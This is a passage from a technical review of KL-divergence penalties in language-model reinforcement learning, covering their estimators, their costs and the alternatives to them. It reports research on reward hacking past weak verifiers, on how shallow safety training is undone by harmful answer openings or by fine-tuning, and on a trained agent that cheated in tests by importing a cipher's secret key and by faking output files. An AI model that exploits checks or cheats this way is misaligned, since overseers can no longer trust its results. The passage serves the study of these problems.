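With a fixed KL budget, a longer conversation therefore lowers the average KL per token without improving the behaviour. Cohen and colleagues retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

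A per-token limit on KL divergence can also mislead, because small divergences add up over a long output. An average of 0.04 nats per token comes to 40 nats over 1,000 tokens.

### Safety training also changes the first few tokens most

Training language models to refuse harmful requests shows a similar pattern. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and measured the KL between each safety-trained model's predictions and its base model's at every token of the answer. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

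A few tokens are enough because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely, just as the teacher only had to start the silence.

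The weakness appears when an answer begins harmfully. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 produced harmful content in 42% of cases, and given 40 tokens, it did so in 57%. In ordinary RLHF, a policy that always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one. Qi and colleagues added 256 artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This raised the KL at later tokens and cut the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5%.

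These KL measurements are taken on harmful answers that the safety-trained model would rarely write. They show where training changed the model's predictions on such text, but they do not give the model's total KL on its own outputs, which is the quantity in the usual penalty.

When safety depends on the first few tokens of a response, a penalty can protect those tokens. Fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated this with a constraint that held the first five tokens much closer to the safety-trained model than later tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. They derive this constraint from a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each token position. When the models were fine-tuned on an ordinary task, solving school maths problems, the constraint modestly lowered Llama-2's score from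 41.7% to 37.4% and did not lower Gemma's.

Later work suggests that the concentration in early tokens depends on the training method. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the concentration arises because the base model predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun, so late tokens contribute little to the training signal. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and the difference was still large at tokens 20 to 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards, and found that KL from the base model stayed high throughout the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones.

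### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead of the penalty. Their candidate is an imitator designed to underestimate probabilities, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

This pessimistic imitator keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about how its demonstrator acts and uses only the most plausible ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The imitator takes the first action with probability 60%, the second with 30% and the third never. The remaining 10% reflects disagreement between the hypotheses and is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

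The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses correctly describes the demonstrator. A parameter α sets how implausible a hypothesis must become before the imitator ignores it. If α is below 1% of the correct hypothesis's initial weight, then with at least 99% probability the imitator never ignores that hypothesis, and so never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

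The pessimistic imitator solves the triangle problem because it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the probabilities in the reference distribution can only raise a policy's KL from it, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take some action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and any policy with finite KL from the imitator avoids it completely. Quantilizers also protect by capping each probability.

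The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, has a finite expected value. The probability of asking therefore falls towards zero, though the number of requests may still grow without limit. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

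A test of the idea used a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 32,768 time steps, including roughly 12,300 client requests, the imitator needed help about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

Nobody yet knows how to build a faithful version for language, because it would need to track every plausible hypothesis about human behaviour and no practical method approximates this. An obvious substitute is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses. The policy must also be free to do nothing when the imitator is too uncertain, preferably with a person available to answer.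 A policy kept this close to human behaviour might never do much better than people do.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a measure of agreement between models that can already be computed. Its algorithm picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average over all k. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. If one of three models gives an output a 50% chance and the other two give it one in a million, then with s = 2 the algorithm accepts that output only about 6 of every million times it is drawn.

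For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the user does not need to know which models those are. The protection fails if all the models share the same flaw. In practice, even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text, which would make the algorithm abstain most of the time.

### When the reference model already hacks

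A reference model can also be untrustworthy for the simpler reason that it already produces the exploit quite often. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this for verifiable rewards, where an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. They call a wrong answer a hack if the check accepts it, as when a program passes every available test but fails on inputs that the tests leave out. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer.

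Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward here, so the exponential tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The KL penalty therefore preserves the reference model's ratio of correct answers to hacks but cannot improve it. If the reference model's answers to a prompt are 30% correct, 30% hacks and 40% rejected, the optimal policy at a small β gives about 50% correct answers and 50% hacks.

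Without a KL penalty, training can raise the ratio of hacks to correct answers. Moya and colleagues work out a simple case with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. In this case, training favours whichever accepted answer is already more common, so a model that starts with more hacks than correct answers keeps shifting towards hacks.

They also prove that if training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, KL never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of answers that the check accepts at the start. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can differ at a given KL, a policy with a KL of K nats has a hack rate within √(K/2) of the reference model's. If a is 70% and β is 0.1, the KL could reach 3 nats, where √(K/2) is above 1 and the bound allows any hack rate. To guarantee that the hack rate changes by at most 10 percentage points,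 β would have to be 15. At that β, the optimal policy raises the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by only 7%. The bound also limits how far the hack rate can fall, so a strong penalty preserves hacks that the reference model already produces.

No method that relies on the check alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Suppose the labels were swapped, so that hacks counted as correct answers and correct answers as hacks. The check would accept the same answers and training would proceed identically, so an update that removes hacks under one labelling removes correct answers under the other. This rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a penalty may still work well on a particular task, for example if its reference model rarely hacks.

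*Audits* supply the missing information by revealing whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The simplest correction lowers the probability of the hacks that audits find, which amounts to reducing their reward. This can also make correct answers less likely, because both depend on the same network weights. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so any fall in the probability of hacks brings an equal rise in the probability of correct answers. They prove that this projected correction works if the audits cover all the hacks and the correction is strong enough.

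They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with an artificial task. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, but the check looked only at the last pair of the answer. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, hacking and rejected examples, and then trained for 20 rounds with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs:

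| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Check only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

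Training on the check alone nearly eliminated correct answers, while the acceptance rate rose to almost 100%. When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, the projected correction needed only 72 audits per run on average. The projection sped up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, 85% of answers were correct with it and 66% without it, but it did not improve the final result.

None of these runs used a KL penalty, so the limits on the penalty are proved but not tested. The exponential tilt suggests that, if every prompt had started with the same mix of answers, an ideal penalised run with a small β might have got about 44% correct, far above 2% but far below 97%. Auditing was also unusually easy in this task because a program could compute the right answer exactly. Audits of real work would need people or more thorough tests, and the guarantee does not cover systematic mistakes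 in their verdicts.

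## What does the penalty cost, and what do recent language-model recipes use instead?

The exponential tilt does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs that earn the same reward, so a KL penalty cannot remove hacks that an automatic check accepts. The tilt also explains why, even when the reward is right, a penalised policy can lose variety and may never learn to do what the reference model hardly ever does.

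### Loss of diversity

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety to the optimal policy itself, which multiplies the reference model's odds of one output over another by exp(reward difference/β).

Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.01, the first answer becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen's group describes as commonly used, the factor is about 10⁴³. A gap of 0.1 may be well within the reward model's error, so the policy can stop producing a good answer because of noise.

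Some developers have tried reversing the order of the distributions in the penalty, to KL(q ‖ p), because this direction has a reputation for preserving variety. The optimal policy then has a different form, β · q(y)/[Λ − r(y)], where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Applied to the same two answers, the two formulas leave the answer that scores 0.9 with these shares:

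| β | Usual penalty, KL(p ‖ q) | Reversed penalty, KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0045% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the policy concentrates on the top answer under both directions of the KL penalty when β is small. It does so much more slowly under the reversed penalty, though the same β may not give the same strength of penalty in the two columns.

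Verifiable rewards cause a different problem, because every correct answer scores the same. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, at every β and for either direction of the KL divergence. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct ones.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which output the policy favours depends on β. In one of the group's simulations, one good output had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1.0 but was 6.7 times rarer under the reference model. Under the usual penalty, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched from favouring the more common output to favouring the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

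The distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe happens without the KL penalty, so the penalty itself does not explain the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The two answers in the example would then get 53% and 47%.

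*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives some probability to every output if the reference model does. A probability of one in 22,000 satisfies the theorem but is too small to produce varied answers in practice.

The loss matters most when a user can try several answers and keep the best. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), training with verifiable rewards often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many does. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 20% of its attempts, and after training it always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. Its success rate on one attempt rises from 20% to 50%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts falls from 89% to 50%.

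More varied output isn't always better, however. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small model trained on mathematics did better with the usual direction of KL than with the reversed one, probably because, according to the paper, the reversed penalty kept the output more random than is useful for mathematics. The method also uses KL to assign credit for a success to particular tokens, so the comparison may not apply to an ordinary penalty.

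### A remedy that rewards rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the optimal policy gives all good answers the same probability. In each batch, their method takes the answers that score above a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference model, z, as an anchor. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β · ln[q(z)/q(y)]

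Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 30% and 2%, and β is 0.1. The common answer keeps its reward of 1, and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 · ln 15, or 1.27. This bonus exactly cancels the rare answer's disadvantage in the tilt. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards, so the policy stays close to the reference model on those answers.

The group reports that the method made outputs more varied without reducing their quality. They tested it on language models, with both verifiable and other rewards, and on a model that designs molecules. It worked with both forward and reverse KL.

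The bonus can do harm when the reward is faulty. If a gibberish text scores above the threshold and is 10³⁰ times less likely than the anchor under the reference model, it earns a bonus of 6.9 points at β = 0.1. The new reward therefore removes the penalty's strongest feature, its protection against improbable exploits. In practice, only outputs sampled in a batch can receive the bonus, and text this improbable is almost never sampled at the start of training. The remedy still seems safest where scores above the threshold can be trusted.

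### A ceiling on what the policy can learn

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model solves a problem with probability a. Under the tilt, the optimal success rate is

a · exp(1/β) / [a · exp(1/β) + 1 − a]

At β = 0.1, a problem that the reference model solves one time in a thousand ends up solved 96% of the time, but one that it solves one time in a million ends up solved only 2% of the time. Always solving the harder problem would require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, and the resulting penalty of 1.38 would exceed the reward of 1.

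Removing the penalty raises this ceiling, but the policy may still not reach it, because a batch of a few hundred samples will almost never contain a one-in-a-million success. *SAGE* (2026) describes the penalised objective as stable but confined to what the reference model already does. The paper points to rare, valid lines of reasoning that would earn the full reward but that training neglects.

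Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues fit the idea that the penalty reduces accuracy more when the reference model is weak. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on school maths problems with an exact check of the answer. Compared with training without a KL penalty, adding one lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for the smaller model, which started at 3%, and by only half a point for the larger model, which started at 37.5%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a penalty can also lower a score by slowing training.

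### Moving the reference, or flattening the reward

One way around the ceiling is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, k rounds of these reference resets have the same effect as dividing β by k. But Ackermann et al. measured higher true reward with resets than with any fixed β, so the benefit must come from the path the policy takes during training.

Their explanation concerns the gradient, the vector of rates at which the average reward changes with each of the network's weights. After each reset, the gradient's length jumped and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. It was therefore important to keep training for a while after the reward stopped rising, so that the next round began in a region where the reward model was more reliable.

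If that is why resets work, one can aim for short gradients directly. *Gradient regularisation* maximises

average proxy reward − γ · (length of its gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. The argument has three steps. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward. In such regions, small changes to an output should barely alter its score either. And if true quality varies smoothly from one output to similar ones, any sudden jump in the proxy must be an error, so avoiding jumps means avoiding errors.

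The group proved a version of this for continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, but text is discrete. A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, and the method might then lead the policy into it. Gradient regularisation adds little computing time. In one experiment, it lengthened an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers for that update took 7.4 seconds.

The next table gives win rates against ready-made answers. A large reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses to instructions.

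| Task and policy | Fixed KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | – |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | – |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
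| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets greatly helped three of the four summary models, but on instructions they were no better than an ordinary penalty. Each round also weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model, so many rounds leave little of the limit on rare outputs that a small total KL would guarantee. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at all three sizes. When the group repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularisation had the largest advantage with the least accurate reward models, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

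The school maths experiments compared an exact check with a small language model that knew the right answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The figures are true accuracy on test problems:

| Training | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
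| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty only hindered training when the reward came from an exact check. When the reward came from the judge, the penalty kept training from ruining the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Policies trained without regularisation learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns, but all these results come from one research group and from models of at most 3 billion parameters.

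Ackermann and colleagues also see a mild form of reward hacking under the exact check. On a harder set of maths problems, unregularised training kept improving accuracy on the easiest fifth after step 250, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Since the check scored the answers correctly, this looks more like training that neglects hard problems than like reward hacking.

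### Measuring distance in the reward model's own features

A KL penalty also discourages harmless changes of wording. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that this restricts the policy more than necessary, and they penalise a different distance instead.

They first train a reward model with a narrow internal layer, which turns each answer into a short list of numbers, z. The training objective pushes this layer to keep what helps predict people's preferences and to discard the rest. The group then computes the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers over the reference model's answers. The policy pays a penalty that grows with the *Mahalanobis distance* of its answers,

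√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

With one feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between an answer and the reference model's average. With several features, it also accounts for correlations between them, so an answer that combines individually ordinary values in an unusual way counts as distant.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were far from the reference model's answers, while the trained policies' normal answers were not. Adding the penalty further improved the trained models in GPT-4's comparisons. The distance can also be used to monitor training. If the features are roughly Gaussian, the squared distance follows a known distribution, which gives a threshold that only 1% of the reference model's answers should exceed. If the share of the policy's answers above that threshold climbs well past 1%, that is a sign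 to stop training or strengthen the penalty.

The method depends on features from the same reward model that the policy is trained against. If the narrow layer discards the information that distinguishes a hack from a good answer, both get the same penalty. The method would also miss exploits that the reference model already produces often, such as padding, because they would not be outliers. The KL penalty has the same weakness for common exploits, but the feature penalty leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

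### Does training stay near the reference model anyway?

A policy trained on its own samples may not need much of a penalty to stay close to its starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Both methods were used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Across dozens of models trained with different settings, reinforcement learning preserved unrelated skills far better at equal performance on the new task.

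Forgetting tracked KL(q ‖ p), averaged over prompts from the new task, where q is the original model. This is the reverse of the direction used in the usual penalty. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to tell even from odd digits and gradually forgot how to classify pictures of clothes. In the toy experiment, the usual direction of KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

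Two further experiments support KL as the explanation. In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number, so many sets of labels are equally right. Supervised training on the correct labels closest in KL to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The second experiment tested whether reinforcement learning benefits from punishing wrong answers. A variant that only imitated the policy's own successes kept its KL about as low, so the important factor seems to be that the model learns from its own samples.

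In the ideal case, if a model solves a problem 20% of the time, discarding its wrong answers gives a policy that always succeeds. Its KL from the original model is ln 5, or 1.6 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. The exponential tilt approaches this same policy as β shrinks to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a success-or-failure reward converges to the nearest always-successful policy that the model can represent.

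Their proof treats training as a series of exact projections, which ordinary gradient steps need not follow. In Moya and colleagues' three-answer case, for example, unpenalised training did not preserve the original proportions of the accepted answers. The nearest policy with a perfect score may also earn that score by hacking, so it is no safer than the score itself. The group does not know why KL on a new task predicts the loss of old skills, and has not tested the pattern on the largest models.

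*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a partial explanation. Supervised training penalises a model for giving the example answers low probability, which can take probability away from older behaviour. Reinforcement learning only needs some of the model's existing behaviour to score well, so it can shift that part and leave the rest unchanged.

### What recent recipes do

Many developers have stopped penalising distance from the reference model when they train on verifiable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of training without the penalty, and a report from the Kimi team as an example of keeping it for stability. Lambert states in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also notes that open-instruct,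 a public training library, still applies the penalty with a fixed β of 0.05.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with and without a KL penalty. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but gave lower reward overall, so they set β to zero. They give no figures for this comparison. Without the penalty, their 9-billion-parameter model rose from 41.9% to 57.2% on a test of terminal tasks. It also improved on software bug-fixing and competition mathematics, which it had not been trained on, so there was no sign of forgetting on those tests.

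These recipes do limit drift from the *sampler*, the copy of the model that generated the answers. To save time, the sampler keeps generating answers while the policy updates, so an answer may come from a version several steps old. The two copies also run on different software, which gives slightly different probabilities even for identical weights. Training corrects for the mismatch using the ratio of the two probabilities at each token, and a few extreme ratios can ruin an update. Ivison and colleagues saw more instability once a task took over ten turns, and no instability in pilot runs with fewer than five.

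The classic safeguard, PPO's clipping, stops a token from pushing the policy further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Ivison's group used a newer method, DPPO, which ignores tokens whose probability has changed by more than 0.1. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, the ratio is 5, so clipping would act, but DPPO keeps the token because the difference is only 0.0004. If a common token's probability falls from 90% to 75%, the ratio of 0.83 is within the clipping range, but DPPO ignores the token because the difference is 0.15. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, describes similar filters in GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

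A limit on drift from the sampler can't replace a penalty towards the reference model, because the sampler moves along with the policy. If each of 500 updates shifts the policy in the same direction by a KL of 0.0001 nats, the total KL from the starting point is about 25 nats, rather than the 0.05 given by adding up the steps, because KL grows with the square of the distance. Such limits keep training numerically stable but don't stop the policy from moving steadily towards an exploit.

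### Can verifiable rewards do without the penalty?

Lambert argues for dropping the penalty when rewards are verifiable, because such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. An exact check of a numerical answer leaves little to exploit, and the school maths results are consistent with the view that the penalty then does more harm than good. Hard problems also require the policy to find solutions that the reference model rarely produces, and the penalty limits the policy most on these problems.

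But many checks are far weaker than an exact match. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their original 14,601 terminal tasks, it judged that 76% had checks too weak to confirm that the work was complete. It found the answer or the tests in the starting files of another 11%, and no problem in only 8%. The reviewer may have been too strict, and a weak check does not mean that the policy exploited it, but the team repaired or dropped all the faulty tasks for a later version of the dataset.

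They also found two clear attempts at cheating in the trained model's test runs. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's internals, after calling this cheating in its reasoning. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. A KL penalty might not have prevented either, because it does little against verifier errors that the reference model already exploits.

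Some automatic rewards don't check responses against anything outside the model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own responses. The policy could score perfectly by giving the same answer to every question. The proposed method keeps a KL penalty on the reasoning but removes both the penalty and the direct training signal from the final answer. According to its proof, a policy that reaches agreement by abandoning real reasoning incurs a KL penalty that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

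That proof assumes that degenerate reasoning stays improbable under the reference model at a constant fraction of positions. Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows that degenerate behaviour does not always stay improbable, because the teacher's continued silence soon added almost no KL.

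## How is KL estimated for a language model?

A model that writes token by token gives the exact probability of any single text, but the KL divergence is a sum over all texts. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, which is typical of recent models, the sum has about 10⁵¹ terms for ten-token answers alone. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models, but they don't expect one for neural networks.

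Developers therefore sample some outputs from the policy and average a suitable quantity over them.

### Three estimates from one sample

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post, compared three such quantities. For an output y sampled from the policy, with probability p under the policy and q under the reference model, they are

k1 = ln(p/q)

k2 = ½ · [ln(p/q)]²

k3 = ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

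k1 is the familiar log ratio, so its average is the KL, but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is not exactly the KL. k3 adds q/p − 1 to k1. The average of q/p over the policy's outputs is Σ p · (q/p) = Σ q = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 is still right on average. It is also never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x.

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B. The true KL is then 0.368 nats:

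| | A | B | Average under the policy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy p | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Reference q | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

k3 became popular because it is supposed to be less noisy than k1. Schulman tested the estimators on two bell curves of equal width. At a KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value and that of k3 only 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 and 1.7, and Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

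In the table, though, k3 is slightly noisier than k1. A result that Amini and colleagues prove about the added term implies that k3 has the lower variance only if the variance of q/p is less than twice the sum of KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p). Here the variance is 1.778 and the limit 1.758. For Schulman's bell curves, the condition holds up to a KL of about 0.63 nats, just above the largest value in the post. Keeping the reference at 0.5 and 0.5 and changing the policy shows how quickly the comparison turns:

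| Policy | True KL | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.005 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.555 | 0.195 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0.674 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.457 | 4.467 |

In the last row, 99 samples out of 100 give a k3 of 0.19 and the other gives 45, so a small batch will usually give a KL estimate that is far too low. k3 works very well while the two models are close, but it becomes unreliable once the policy almost never produces something that the reference model often produces.

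Amini and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The noise in k3 came from rare negative reviews, which the original model wrote far more often, and they attribute k3's low average to numerical error. They computed k3 on whole texts, but training software usually computes it token by token, which makes the ratios less extreme.

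### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

A developer who only wants to monitor KL needs a correct value. Training also needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights. Changing the weights changes both the value of the estimate for each output and how often the policy produces that output. For k1 or k3, the gradient of the KL therefore has two parts:

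∇KL = average of ∇k(y) + average of k(y) · ∇ln p(y)

If developers add the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates it with the samples held fixed, which gives only ∇k(y). If they subtract it from the reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm multiplies it by ∇ln p(y), as it does with any reward, which gives only the other part of the gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers mistakenly differentiate only the estimate.

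For k1 the part from the loss is worthless. The reference model is fixed, so ∇k1 = ∇ln p(y), and its average is

Σ p(y) · ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

On average, then, k1 in the loss applies no penalty and only adds noise. For the same reason, k1 in the reward gives the full gradient of the KL. Although k2 gives the wrong value for the KL, it gives the right gradient when placed in the loss, because differentiating the square gives ln(p/q) · ∇ln p(y), the same as k1 in the reward.

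When k3 is in the loss, its gradient is (1 − q/p) · ∇ln p(y). The term with the 1 averages to zero as before, leaving −Σ q(y) · ∇ln p(y), the gradient of KL(q ‖ p). So this loss penalises the divergence with p and q swapped. As Tang and Munos point out, this effect is accidental. It comes entirely from the term Schulman added to reduce noise.

k3 in the reward gives the gradient of KL(p ‖ q) *minus* that of KL(q ‖ p), which can point the wrong way. The next table shows the average gradient with respect to the probability of A in the two-output example. A positive number means that the penalty pushes this probability down from 0.9 towards the reference model's 0.5.

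| Estimate and placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| True gradient of KL(p ‖ q) | 2.20 |
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 2.20 |
| k3 in the loss | 4.44 |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 |

With k3 in the reward, the policy moves further from the reference model. The penalty is largest on B, the output that training has made rarer, so the policy learns to produce B even less.

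Reversing the KL changes both the optimal policy and the size of the push. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the exponential tilt pads more than 99.9% of the time, while the optimum under the reversed penalty pads 91% of the time. At β = 1, the tilt pads less often than the reversed-penalty optimum, at 23% compared with 32%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the factors that multiply ∇ln p(y) for a single sample. The correct factor is ln(p/q), and k3 in the loss replaces it with 1 − q/p. The two are nearly equal when p and q are close. If the policy has made an output 1,000 times likelier, the correct factor is 6.9, but k3's is just under 1, its upper limit. If the policy has made an output 1,000 times rarer, the correct factor is −6.9 and k3's is −999. k3 therefore only weakly discourages new behaviour, including new exploits, and occasionally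 makes a huge correction when the policy samples an output it had made very rare. The paper that introduced GRPO, the algorithm that made k3 in the loss common, cites Schulman's post for it, but that post is about measuring KL and doesn't discuss its use as a loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still puts k3 in the loss, and advises developers to publish which estimate they used and where they put it.

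### What happened when models trained with each version

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with an exact check of each answer, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
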